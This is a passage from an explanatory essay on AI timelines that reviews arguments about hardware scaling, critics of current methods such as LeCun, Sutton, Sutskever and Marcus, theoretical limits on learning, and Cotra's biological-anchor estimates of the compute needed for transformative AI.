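Training with 4-bit numbers, another of Fu's suggestions, could nearly double speed again. Nvidia's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* reports that Llama 3.1 405B trains 1.9 times as fast in 4-bit as in 8-bit, though Nvidia is describing its own product. Even with perfect utilisation, 4-bit training would yield only about a tenfold gain, equal to some 17 months of growth at the recent rate. Fu's argument is therefore good against the claim that hardware gains are already over, but weaker against the claim that they will run out.

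The two men debated on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026) and agreed on much about the present. Both think AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks, are already very useful.

### The cost of running human-level AI

The cost of running a human-level system, rather than training it, is central to Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023). They define transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks, including physical ones, at human cost or less. They put its chance by 2043 at 0.4%, which they get by multiplying the probabilities of ten steps, each conditional on the earlier ones.

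"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" gives a 16% chance that the cost of running AGI equivalent to one person will fall below $25 an hour. It estimates that the brain performs 1e20 to 1e21 FLOP/s, as much as 100,000 to a million H100s, and gives an 80% chance that AGI will need between 10,000 times less and 10,000 times more than that. It estimates that 2023 hardware was about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than the brain and expects at most a hundredfold improvement in 15 years.

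That leaves a roughly thousandfold gap, so AGI would be cheap enough only if it needed less than a thousandth of the computation they attribute to the brain. Treating their range as a bell curve gives a probability of about 17%, close to their figure. This result depends heavily on the brain estimate, and the same method would give about 50% if the brain did a thousand times less computation than they think.

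They give a 46% chance to the other hardware step, a large enough expansion of chip and power production. They think production will be easy if AGI needs about 100,000 silicon wafers, the discs from which manufacturers cut chips, and nearly impossible if it needs a billion.

The remaining steps cover algorithms, faster learning, robots, and avoiding wars and other disruptions. Even if both hardware steps were certain, multiplying the probabilities would give only about 5%.

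The authors acknowledge that multiplying ten probabilities is likely to produce a small number. The result will be too low if AGI could arrive by a route that skips one of the steps. It will also be too low if the forecaster judges each step in isolation, because success at one often makes the next more likely. For example, both hardware steps would be easier if AGI needed little computation.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that their steps are general enough to cover different routes, and that they adjusted for earlier successes. For instance, they assume that a world close to AGI would build chip factories much faster than we do today. It is hard to judge whether they adjusted enough, since nobody has experience of such a world. Their figure is also low partly because their target is demanding, so it is little guide to whether a laboratory will have expensive human-level AI by 2043. They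 consider AGI likely eventually.

### When growth might slow, and what could make up for it

Ord predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026" in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* in February 2026. He thought developers could still raise the compute for reinforcement learning perhaps a hundredfold, and a large amount of new hardware was about to arrive. After that, he expected scaling to matter perhaps half as much as before. In the July interview, he gave 2038 as his median date for transformative AI, which he defines as AI able to take over the world and at least double the pace of science. His 80% range runs from about three years to more than a century.

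One reply is that better algorithms and chips would keep progress fast even if spending levelled off. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the gain from algorithms at about 3x a year and from hardware at 1.4x. Together, these gains would increase effective compute tenfold every 1.6 years if AI investment stayed at a constant share of GDP.

This reply assumes that algorithms would improve as fast as before with less new compute for experiments. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, they would improve more slowly. If compute grew by only 1.4x a year, their figure of 0.95 implies that algorithms would also improve by only about 1.4x a year. A tenfold gain in effective compute would then take about three and a half years.

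AI-run research could break this link. If AI systems could choose better experiments, researchers would learn more from each unit of compute, and slower growth in chips would matter less. Ord considers an explosion of self-improvement credible but unlikely. He argues that writing code may not be what holds research back, and that current systems haven't shown they can choose the important problems or invent new architectures. Even if AI could do everything human researchers do, he thinks progress might level off as the remaining problems became harder.

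## The view that current methods fall short at any affordable scale

Ord and Dettmers doubt that the inputs to AI can keep growing. Other critics think present methods would fall short even if the inputs did keep growing, because they lack something that more compute cannot supply. The best known are Yann LeCun, Richard Sutton, Ilya Sutskever and Gary Marcus, who disagree about what is missing. A few researchers have also tried to prove mathematically that present methods fall short, either of human-like AI in general or of reliable language models.

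### What the critics think is missing

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning and for years led Meta's AI research. He argues that text is too thin a record of the world to produce human-level intelligence, and he supports this with a comparison of data. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun puts the flow of data through the optic nerves at about 2 megabytes a second:

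16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 MB ≈ 1.2e14 bytes

The 15.6 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3.1 405B are about 60 trillion bytes of text, which would take a person reading eight hours a day more than 200,000 years to read. A small child has taken in about twice as much data through sight alone. This comparison overstates how much information vision provides, since what we see at one moment is nearly identical to what we see the next. LeCun replies that this redundancy is useful, because a system can only learn to predict what has some regularity.

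LeCun wants to build a "world model", a network that predicts how a scene will change and how each possible action would affect it. His design predicts an abstract summary of the next scene instead of every pixel, because details such as the movement of leaves are unpredictable and mostly irrelevant. To plan, the system would imagine the results of many sequences of actions and choose the one that best meets its goal. A language model generates one token after another, and LeCun argues that its errors compound. In 2025 Meta tested his idea with V-JEPA 2, a model trained on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. It could plan simple movements for robot arms in laboratories that were not in its training data. That is good evidence that the method works, but picking up and moving objects is much simpler than skilled human work. LeCun left Meta at the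 end of 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence, a company that develops such systems.

Sutton objects to where language models get their knowledge. In a September 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he argued that a language model learns what a person would say, whereas an intelligent agent learns what will happen. A model that predicts text has no goal in the outside world, so it can't learn from events there that it was wrong. It also stops learning once its developers release it. Sutton favors agents that act, observe the results and keep learning from them throughout their lives, as animals do. He accepts that language models use enormous amounts of compute, as "The Bitter Lesson" recommends, but they also depend on human knowledge, and he expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them.

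Patel objected that developers could train a model on text first and let it learn from experience afterwards. Reinforcement learning already does some of this in mathematics and programming, where answers can be checked. Sutton was unconvinced because he considers solving mathematical problems very different from learning how the world works. His point about learning after release is harder to answer, because a model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it.

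*Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (2026) comes close to combining the two proposals. It describes one system that learns by observation, as LeCun wants, and another that learns by acting, as Sutton wants. A third system generates internal signals that switch between them. According to the paper, current models still lack a key component of intelligence, the ability to learn as humans do.

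Sutskever's criticism carries particular weight because he helped start the scaling era at OpenAI. On the same podcast in November 2025, he called 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and said that the field was returning to an age of research, now with very large computers. He considers poor generalisation the basic problem. Models do extremely well on tests, yet a model asked to fix a bug may introduce a second one, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second. He compared models to a student who masters every known technique in competitive programming by practising for 10,000 hours, except that models practise far more. He thought a second student, who does nearly as well after 100 hours, would probably have the better career.

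He doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what AI can do, and thought a system that learns as well as a person was five to 20 years away. He said he had ideas about how to get there but would not describe them, so outsiders cannot assess them. A few days later he clarified on social media that scaling would keep bringing improvements, but something important would still be missing.

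Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued since the 1990s that neural networks do not reliably learn abstract rules. In an early experiment, he trained a small network to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers, which end in 0. A person would infer that the output always equals the input, but the network failed on odd numbers because no answer in its training data ended in 1. Marcus thinks large models have the same weakness, hidden by the amount of data they are trained on, and that they become unreliable when a problem differs enough from that data. He would combine neural networks with symbolic components, meaning explicit rules, variables and databases that a program can apply exactly.

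Marcus wrote in Fortune (2025) that he had warned in March 2022 of "serious holes in the scaling argument", including that the measures which improved with scale did not capture real comprehension. In Communications of the ACM, he described reasoning models as the latest attempt to overcome the inherent limits of language models and argued that their written reasoning is less impressive than it looks. Models have improved a great deal since 2022, including on tests designed to be hard for them. Marcus can reply that the tests still miss what matters, but his claim is then hard to check unless he says in advance what result would change his mind. He also argues that leading models support his view because they now write and run programs to reach their answers, and a program is a symbolic component. If so, part of his disagreement with the developers is about what to call their systems.

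LeCun and Sutton reject the basis of current systems, which is training a network to predict what people write. Marcus would keep such networks as one part of a larger design. Sutskever rejects only the idea that scale is enough. LeCun, Sutton and Sutskever still expect neural networks of some kind to reach human level, so they object to present methods rather than to deep learning as a whole. None of the four has published an estimate of how much compute his alternative would need. LeCun and Sutskever have a financial interest in the question, because both run companies founded on the view that the leading laboratories are missing something.

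### A proof that human-like AI is infeasible

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) makes the most sweeping theoretical claim. It claims to prove that no method of training AI on data can feasibly produce human-like AI.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, working in ideal conditions. She can draw as many examples as she likes, free of charge and without errors, from a distribution D. Each example pairs a situation with something a human might do in it. She can use any machine-learning method, including ones nobody has invented. Her task is to find a program A, no longer than a set limit, that behaves somewhat like a person:

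Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours a human might show in that situation. The fraction is the chance of picking a human-like behaviour at random. The margin ε(n) can be small, but it must not shrink too fast as n, the length of the situation's description, increases. If ten out of 1,000 behaviours would be human-like, guessing succeeds 1% of the time and the program has to do only a little better. Ingenia's method needs only a non-negligible chance of finding such a program.

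The proof compares this task with Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem that computer scientists already know to be hard. The solver receives examples that each pair a string of bits with a label of 0 or 1. It is told that either a short, fast program predicts every label correctly or no short program does meaningfully better than a coin toss, and it must find out which is true.

Suppose Ingenia had a fast method that always worked. Someone trying to solve Perfect-vs-Chance could give it the problem's examples and test the resulting program on new ones. If the program beat chance, a perfect program must exist, and if it didn't, none does. Ingenia's method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. But that problem is NP-hard, so a fast general solution to it would also provide fast solutions to a huge class of problems for which nobody has found any. Most computer scientists believe no such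 solution exists, in which case Ingenia's method can't exist either.

"Fast" here means that the computation grows no faster than some fixed power of n. If it instead doubled with each extra bit in the description, a fivefold increase in compute, about a year's growth at the recent rate, would extend the description by only two bits. Real engineers have worse data than Ingenia, so van Rooij and colleagues treat their result as a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task. They conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be like a human mind, and that systems that seem humanlike are "decoys".

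Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, replies that D has two meanings in the argument. It is the distribution of human behaviour in Ingenia's story, but in the proof it can be any distribution from which a fast program can draw examples. The proof needs the broader meaning because the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance need not resemble human behaviour. A method could therefore learn human behaviour and still fail on them.

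Human behaviour is highly structured. A chess player's moves, for example, follow the rules of chess. The distributions known to be unlearnable are very different, such as the output of a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so that nobody can recover it. Guerzhoy points out that the proof would work just as well with "image recognition" in place of human-like AI. It would then show that no network can learn to label the photographs in the standard ImageNet collection, although networks have done so since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones.

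Defenders of the theorem could answer that people can carry out any algorithm, including a hash function, so human behaviour must contain unlearnable parts. Guerzhoy doubts this, because human working memory is small and people need pen and paper for long calculations. The calculation might be easy to learn if the training data included the written steps, and the task would be artificial if it didn't. People couldn't work out a hash function from its inputs and outputs either, so a machine that failed would be no less human-like.

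The low standard that Ingenia has to meet is also a problem for the paper's conclusion, because language models already predict what people write far better than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues say their result is compatible with such successes because performance cannot scale up to more complex situations. But GPT-3 could process only about 2,000 tokens at once, and current models can process hundreds of thousands. Current models often do worse on very long inputs, but still far better than random guessing. A theorem about what happens as n grows without limit also can't show at what length the difficulty would begin to matter.

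The theorem therefore rules out a fast method that can learn everything, but developers only need one that can learn human behaviour. Guerzhoy says he hasn't proved that such a method is possible. A valid proof that it is impossible would need a mathematical description of human behaviour and would have to account for learning methods whose design suits that behaviour, as the design of image-recognition networks suits photographs.

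### The argument from small exponents

A second theoretical argument accepts that larger models are better and asks what each improvement costs. Coveney and Succi (2025), in *The wall confronting large language models*, approach the question as specialists in computer simulation, where researchers routinely calculate how fast errors fall as they add resources. For language models, they start from the scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues, which have the form:

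L = A / N^α

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. N is the amount of data, parameters or compute, A is a constant, and the exponent α determines how quickly loss falls as N grows. Kaplan and colleagues found exponents of 0.095 for data, about 0.075 for parameters and 0.05 for compute. Dividing the loss by a factor k requires multiplying N by k^(1/α).

| Exponent | Example | To halve the error | To cut it tenfold |
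|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Simulation by random sampling | 4 times the resources | 100 times |
| 0.1 | Language models, a generous round figure | 1,024 times | 10 billion times |
| 0.05 | Language models, compute only | About 1 million times | 1e20 times |

Simulation specialists already consider random sampling slow to converge. Coveney and Succi conclude that language models can't reach the reliability science requires at any feasible cost, and that this matters more than the popular debate about whether scaling will "hit a wall". They suggest two causes for the small exponents. The features that let networks learn complicated patterns may also produce rare, large errors that take a lot of data to remove. Larger datasets also contain more coincidental correlations. They recommend models that build in knowledge of the problem, such as the laws of physics.

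Coveney and Succi's arithmetic is correct, but it supports their conclusion only if loss measures the errors people care about. They concede that it doesn't quite do so, since predicting a slightly different next word is often harmless. Recent history suggests that the difference between loss and those errors is large. Training compute grew about 1,600-fold from GPT-3 to Grok 4, which at an exponent of 0.05 would reduce the loss by only 31%. The models' abilities improved much more than that figure suggests, although better methods account for some of the improvement.

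There is also a problem with the exponents. Nobody can predict text perfectly, because a writer could often have continued in several ways. Some loss would therefore remain however good the model became, and a better formula adds a constant for it:

L = E + A / N^α

*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) compared fits with and without E on six Pythia models, all trained on 300 billion tokens. Leaving out E changed the fitted exponent by nearly a factor of two and made the average squared error of the fit almost ten times as large. With an exponent of 0.2 instead of 0.1, halving the avoidable loss would take 32 times the resources instead of 1,024 times.

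Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026) answer both objections in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*. They argue that a scientific method should converge on the right answer, and that stopping when the loss is "small enough" is a poor substitute. Even if loss is only a rough guide, they say, its slow decline shows that the method is inefficient. They accept that the constant E exists and that the exponent for the avoidable part of the loss may be as high as one third. But E makes up a growing share of the total loss as a model grows, so the total falls as slowly as before. If E is 1% of the loss at the smallest scale, it becomes the larger part once N passes about a million, which is tiny by current standards.

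This is true of the total loss, but the right measure is the avoidable part, which a better model could remove. A hypothetical model might have a loss of 2.0, of which 1.7 is unavoidable. With an exponent of one third, eight times the resources would halve the avoidable part, from 0.3 to 0.15. The total would fall only from 2.0 to 1.85, and a curve fitted without a constant for the unavoidable part would have an exponent of 0.05 or less. The total falls slowly mostly because text is unpredictable, which would limit even a perfect model.

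Succi and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect small exponents. They use a formula by Sharma and Kaplan in which the exponent α is about 4/d, where d is the number of independent dimensions needed to describe the data. They put d at around 100 for language models, which gives an exponent of 0.04, and rough or irregular data would lower it further. They conclude that any dataset with more than 40 dimensions must have an exponent below 0.1. But they introduce the formula as a lower bound, so the true exponent could be higher.

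The argument is most useful as a warning about pretraining alone. Coveney and Succi's example is GPT-4.5, for which OpenAI charged 15 to 30 times as much as for GPT-4o. It wrote better but made no substantial gains in mathematics and science. They contrast it with o3, which OpenAI improved with reinforcement learning and long reasoning, and acknowledge that loss is an even weaker guide to such models. Their exponents are therefore weak evidence about the combination of methods that developers now use.

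### What a survey of researchers found

Many researchers share prominent critics' doubts about scaling. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed 475 people for a report on the future of the field. About 76% of those who answered the relevant question thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI.

About 67% of the respondents worked mainly in universities, 19% were in corporate research and about 20% were students. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on embodied AI (AI with a physical body). If the AGI questions drew similar numbers, the 76% figure is based on the answers of roughly 150 to 260 people, who may have had stronger views than the other respondents.

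The question's wording leaves unclear what respondents were rejecting. TechSpot described it as a question about adding computing power and data to current models, which is close to asking whether pretraining alone is enough. But "current AI approaches" could also cover every method now in use. Someone who expects AGI to arrive after several more years of ordinary improvements could reasonably have answered either way. AGI also has several definitions, and anyone who took it to include robots had another reason to doubt that current approaches would reach it.

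Other answers suggest that many respondents shared the critics' more specific concerns. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 62% thought symbolic methods would have to make up at least half of any system that reasoned at human level, much as Marcus argues. Three quarters of those who answered on embodied AI considered a body important for the future of AI research. The report, written by 24 researchers, also lists weaknesses in existing systems, which The Decoder summarises as long-term planning, continual learning, memory of past events, causal reasoning and interaction with the real world. The report's chapter on embodied AI nevertheless finds "no intrinsic obstacles" so far to building agents with human-level abilities.

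AAAI published the results in March 2025, six months after OpenAI released o1-preview, so respondents had seen little of what models trained to reason at length could do. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Those results and the rise in scores on the GPQA science test are evidence against the view that current methods cannot produce difficult multi-step reasoning, but they have little bearing on doubts about continual learning or physical work. No later survey repeating the question had turned up by October 2026, so it isn't clear how many of the 76% have changed their minds.

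## Estimates of the compute required, from brains and evolution

The human brain is the only working example of human-level intelligence, so forecasters have long used it to estimate how much compute a machine would need. In 1998 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the brain performs about 1e14 operations a second, and in 2005 the futurist Ray Kurzweil estimated about 1e16. Each projected when affordable computers would match his estimate. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, reasoned from similar trends and has for many years given a 50% chance of AGI by 2028.

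A machine as fast as the brain would still need the right software. Open Philanthropy's *New report on how much computational power it takes* explains that training uses computation and data to produce software that nobody would know how to write directly. Later forecasters have therefore estimated both the FLOP/s needed to run a human-level system and the total FLOP needed to train it.

### Running a human-level system

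The most detailed estimate of the first is by Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, who consulted more than 30 experts. Neurons signal to each other with brief electrical pulses, called spikes, which pass through junctions called synapses. Carlsmith's main method counts the spikes and allows some arithmetic for the effect of each one:

(1e14 to 1e15 synapses) × (0.1 to 1 spikes per second) × (1 to 100 FLOP per spike) ≈ 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s

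The middle of that range, in orders of magnitude, is 1e15.

He compares this with estimates scaled up from artificial systems that imitate part of the brain. Those based on the visual cortex suggest his range isn't much too low. Some models of the retina imply higher estimates, but he gives them little weight because the retina differs from the rest of the brain.

He also uses the brain's energy supply to estimate an upper limit on its computation. By Landauer's principle, a law of physics, erasing one bit of information takes at least about 3e-21 joules at body temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7e21 bits a second. If every FLOP erases at least one bit, the brain can't do more than about 7e21 FLOP/s.

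Carlsmith concludes that 1e15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 1e21 is required. A machine might do the same work with far less computation than the brain uses. He also assumes that the computer has enough memory and can move data fast enough, which real chips often can't, so a single H100 might not be able to run a human-level system even though it performs about 1e15 FLOP/s.

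Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues for a lower figure in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). He starts from Carlsmith's calculation but uses the lower part of each range, with at most 1e14 spikes through synapses per second and one FLOP per spike. That gives 1e14 FLOP/s, which he considers a generous upper bound because a programmer who understood the brain's methods wouldn't have to simulate its neurons. He points out that a laptop can multiply two numbers vastly faster than it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator multiplying them. He thinks this alone might reduce the requirement by a factor of 100, though he doesn't justify the number.

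Byrnes gives a 75% chance that one gaming computer from 2023 could run an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, once engineers had spent a few years making the AI efficient. He also argues that the brain stores less than 100 billion bits of learned information (about 12 gigabytes), which would fit in the memory of a high-end graphics card. Graphics chips reach their rated speed only when they multiply large, dense blocks of numbers, but the brain's connections are sparse, so a program that copied its wiring directly might need a chip rated at 1e17 FLOP/s. Byrnes expects programmers to find a layout that suits the chip better.

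Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give a far higher figure for the brain, 1e20 to 1e21 FLOP/s. If 1e14 spikes pass through synapses each second, that is one to ten million FLOP per spike, which would require a great deal of computation inside each cell. It would also put the brain at 1/70 to 1/7 of the maximum FLOP/s that its energy supply allows.

Language models are some evidence against such a high figure. Llama 3.1 405B takes about 8e11 FLOP per token, so it can produce text at human reading speed, about five tokens a second, with 4e12 FLOP/s. That is 250 times less than Carlsmith's figure and at least 25 million times less than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's. Llama can't do much of what a person can, but those other abilities would have to require an extraordinary amount of computation to account for a factor of millions.

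How many human-level systems the world could run depends on which of these estimates is right. At its rated speed, the Colossus 2 data centre performs about 1.1e21 FLOP/s. That would be enough for about 11 million brains by Byrnes's figure, about a million by Carlsmith's, and between one and 11 by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's.

### From running to training

A person takes about 30 years, or a billion seconds, to reach full productivity. If the brain performs 1e15 FLOP/s, it uses about 1e24 FLOP in that time, less than a thirtieth of what Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. Byrnes points out that the ratio of training compute to running compute is about seven orders of magnitude lower in brains than in extrapolations from language models, and says he has no great explanation for this. Most of the uncertainty about training compute comes from not knowing which of these ratios would apply to a human-level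 AI.

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, tried to cover the whole range. "TAI" is transformative AI, which she defines by its effect on the economy: a single trained model, run in many copies, would have to make economic growth about ten times as fast. She first estimates how much compute it would take to train such a model with the algorithms of 2020, and leaves later improvements in algorithms for a separate step. Her formula is:

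Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the FLOP the model performs per "subjective second", the time in which it processes as much data as a person does in one second. For text, a subjective second covers three or four words. P is the number of parameters. H is the "effective horizon length", the number of subjective seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. Training requires K × P^α stretches of experience, each H subjective seconds long. She takes the constants K and α from earlier experience with machine learning.

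Cotra's central value for F is 1e16, ten times Carlsmith's figure for the brain, because she expects human designs to be less efficient than evolution's. She derives P from F using the number of FLOP per parameter that typical networks perform each time they process an input, which is 1 to 100. She thinks a model would need to process 0.1 to 10 inputs a second to keep up with human speech, reading and reactions. A model with an F of 1e16 would then have between 1e13 and 1e17 parameters. She settles on about 3e14, close to the number of synapses in the brain.

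She uses K = 1,700 and α = 0.8 in a smaller example, a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game in about an hour, as a person can. With 3e9 parameters and 1e11 FLOP per subjective second, it would take about 2e25 FLOP to train and cost $200 million at 2020 prices, so she wasn't surprised that nobody had built one. (Her printed working has 1e11 in place of the number of parameters, which would give 4e26, but her answer matches 3e9.)

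With the same constants, a brain-sized model needs this many stretches of experience:

1,700 × (3e14)^0.8 ≈ 6.5e14

That is about two for each parameter. If each stretch lasts 32 subjective seconds, training takes:

1e16 × 32 × 6.5e14 ≈ 2e32 FLOP

The model would have about 660 million years of experience at human speed. GPT-3's training text would take a person about 3,000 years to read.

Cotra's own median for horizons of this length is 1e31, about 20 times lower. The two estimates can differ because she gives each quantity a probability distribution instead of multiplying central values. Epoch AI's summary of her report gives about 1e32 for the same case. These differences are small compared with her uncertainty about H.

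### How long is the horizon?

Cotra considers any horizon H from one second to several years plausible. Because the compute estimate is proportional to H, this range alone changes it by a factor of more than 10 million. A model that predicts the next word has a very short horizon because it gets feedback almost at once. She thinks a model could learn much ordinary work, such as answering customer calls or writing routine code, from feedback this quick.

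Her argument for long horizons is that a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. The standard training method adjusts a network in the same simple way after every example, and it needs far more experience than a person does. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2, for instance, played for about 7,000 subjective years. Cotra thought researchers were unlikely to design a much more efficient method by hand and would instead have to find one through training, by selecting models that learn well. Evolution seems to have selected animals for their ability to learn over whole lifetimes, so telling which of two models learns better might take months or years of experience.

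She also gives reasons why the horizon could be much shorter. People can judge a model's work immediately and reward the steps that usually lead to good results. A long decision can be broken into short steps of reasoning, which a model can practise separately. Skills learned on short tasks may carry over to longer ones, just as someone who has learned the rules of arithmetic can add numbers of any length. OpenAI's Dota system learned with a horizon of about two minutes, even though games last much longer, because its skill in fast combat made up for mediocre strategy.

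A calculation in her report shows how much depends on these reasons. Suppose a fraction q of the training data teaches one-second skills, the same fraction of the remainder teaches ten-second skills, and so on in tenfold steps up to about 32 years. The average horizon is 4.4 years if q is 0.2 and 15 minutes if q is 0.8.

Researchers later tested part of the formula in much smaller systems. According to *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws*, the compute needed for reinforcement learning follows a power law in model size with a similar exponent, and the multiplier varies a lot between tasks. In a toy task based on recognising handwritten digits, the number of examples needed grew less than proportionally with the horizon, because part of it depended only on the task. If that is true of larger systems, Cotra's formula overstates the compute needed for long horizons, though rare rewards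 could raise it again.

### The six anchors

Cotra combines the brain-sized network, at three horizon lengths, with three other starting points. She calls all six "biological anchors".

| Anchor | Basis | Median (FLOP, 2020 algorithms) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The brain's computation from birth to age 32, multiplied by about 1,000 | 1e28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-sized model, 1 second to 17 minutes | 1e31 | 20% |
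| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes, 1 to 32 years | 3e33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain-sized model, 17 minutes to 12 days | 3e34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Brain-sized model, 12 days to 32 years | 1e38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All the computation in animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 1e41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | — | 10% |

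The lifetime anchor starts from the 1e24 FLOP that a person's brain performs while they grow up. Cotra multiplies this by about 1,000, mainly because existing models need much more experience than people do. Babies may also inherit useful expectations about faces, objects and language that a model would have to learn. When engineers copy something in nature, their version typically costs 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make as the natural one.

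That gives a median of 1e27 FLOP. She then raises it to about 1e28, reasoning that companies would already have built a transformative model if so little compute were enough. She rules out anything below 1e23, the amount DeepMind used to train AlphaStar, its StarCraft program, and partly discounts values up to 1e27. This adjustment removes about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and about 10% of the short-horizon anchor's.

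The genome anchor is based on the size of the human genome, about 750 million bytes, because evolution selected compact instructions for growing a brain rather than each of the brain's connections. Cotra keeps F at 1e16 but reduces the number of parameters to 7.5e8. She uses a horizon of years because feedback in evolution comes over generations. She doubts that researchers could quickly design such a compact system, because each parameter would have to control millions of operations a second and engineers would need to know much more about how genes build brains.

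She finds the genome more useful as a guide to how much of what a model learns requires long experience. Even so, she thinks this anchor predicts more progress than had occurred. A mouse's genome is about the same size as ours, and if genome size determined the cost, a model that could learn new video games would have needed only $2.25 million of compute, but nobody had built one by 2020.

For the evolution anchor, she assumes that the typical ancestor was something like a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs perhaps 10,000 FLOP/s, and that about 1e21 of them were alive at any time. The first neurons appeared roughly 600 million years ago, or about 1e16 seconds:

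1e21 animals × 1e4 FLOP/s × 1e16 seconds = 1e41 FLOP

Cotra thinks researchers could use less compute than evolution did, because animal populations grew as large as their food supply allowed, whether or not that helped intelligence evolve, and survival depended a lot on luck. But her figure covers only nervous systems, and *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* objects that it leaves out the compute needed to simulate the animals' surroundings. Cotra thinks the figure is probably large enough without it, but she isn't confident.

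### Her weights and the combined distribution

Cotra sets her weights starting with the largest compute estimates. She gives a 90% chance that the amount of compute in the evolution anchor, or less, would be enough, and an 80% chance that the amount for the long-horizon network, or less, would be. She then divides the 80% by judgement. Medium horizons get the largest share, 30 percentage points, because she expects the shortcuts described above to help but not to remove the need for long experience altogether.

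The three anchors with the lowest medians together have 35% of the weight, and the medium-horizon network brings the total to 65%. The median of the combined distribution therefore falls among medium horizons, at very roughly 1e35 FLOP, or about 300 billion times GPT-3's training compute. A 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, points out that using the medium-horizon anchor alone would hardly change the result, because the highest and lowest anchors cancel out. The dates she derived from this distribution, with a median around 2050, now look too late, mainly because algorithms improved much faster than she expected.

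### Davidson's version

Tom Davidson, then a colleague of Cotra's at Open Philanthropy, reused her estimate of the compute required in a 2023 model of how quickly AI might transform the economy. His central estimate is that training a system that could do all cognitive work would take about 1e36 FLOP. Because he bases this figure on her anchors, it isn't independent evidence that they are right.

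He also estimates the gap in effective compute between AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them. His central estimate is a factor of 10,000, so AI that could do 20% would take about 1e32 FLOP. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, closing the gap would take four years. If the gap were only a factor of ten, it would take one year.

The gap matters because AI that can do a fifth of cognitive work can already help to design chips and improve algorithms. Effective compute then grows faster, so crossing the gap takes less time than the simple division would give. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that adding this feedback brought the median date forward from 2053 to 2043. Nobody has measured the gap, since no system has reached its upper end. Someone who accepts Davidson's other numbers but thinks the last tasks are much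 harder than the first, such as those that require learning on the job for months, would expect a larger gap and a slower transition.

### Can biology tell us how much compute a machine needs?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the risks of advanced AI, rejected the whole method in 2021. He argued that brains and machines use computation in such different ways that you can infer almost nothing about how much one needs from how much the other uses. He compared this to power consumption: the brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would infer that AGI will arrive once a computer can draw 20 watts. He expected researchers to reach AGI by a route nobody had yet thought of, which might take far less compute than any of the anchors. In a conversation that Byrnes quotes, he said he wouldn't be surprised if people eventually ran AGI on a home computer from 1995.

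Chess supports Yudkowsky's side. By Byrnes's estimate, a network with fewer than 50 million parameters can beat any human player, while a honey bee has about a billion synapses. Predicting the compute needed for chess from the size of the human brain would have given an answer many orders of magnitude too high. The history of language models favours Cotra, though. She expected progress to come from larger training runs and steady improvements in algorithms, and by 2026 it mostly had. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the new approach that Yudkowsky expected had not appeared, although he was right that her dates were too late.

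Her defenders answer that the anchors were not meant to predict exactly how much compute AGI will take. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agrees that nobody is likely to build transformative AI by the brute-force training she describes. He values the method because it shows when compute will be plentiful even on demanding assumptions. If developers can afford runs as large as the long-horizon anchor, anyone who still expects them to fail has to explain what obstacle other than compute will stop them. On this basis he estimated at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two in three by 2100.

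This reply works better for running AI than for training it. The brain is proof that some physical process can produce human intelligence on 20 watts, whatever its exact FLOP/s. But researchers might not find an equivalent program by spending 1e38 FLOP, because they would also need suitable data and tasks to train on. Karnofsky acknowledges that setting these up may be prohibitively difficult. So the higher anchors are upper bounds only if compute is the main obstacle, which LeCun, Sutton and the other critics deny.

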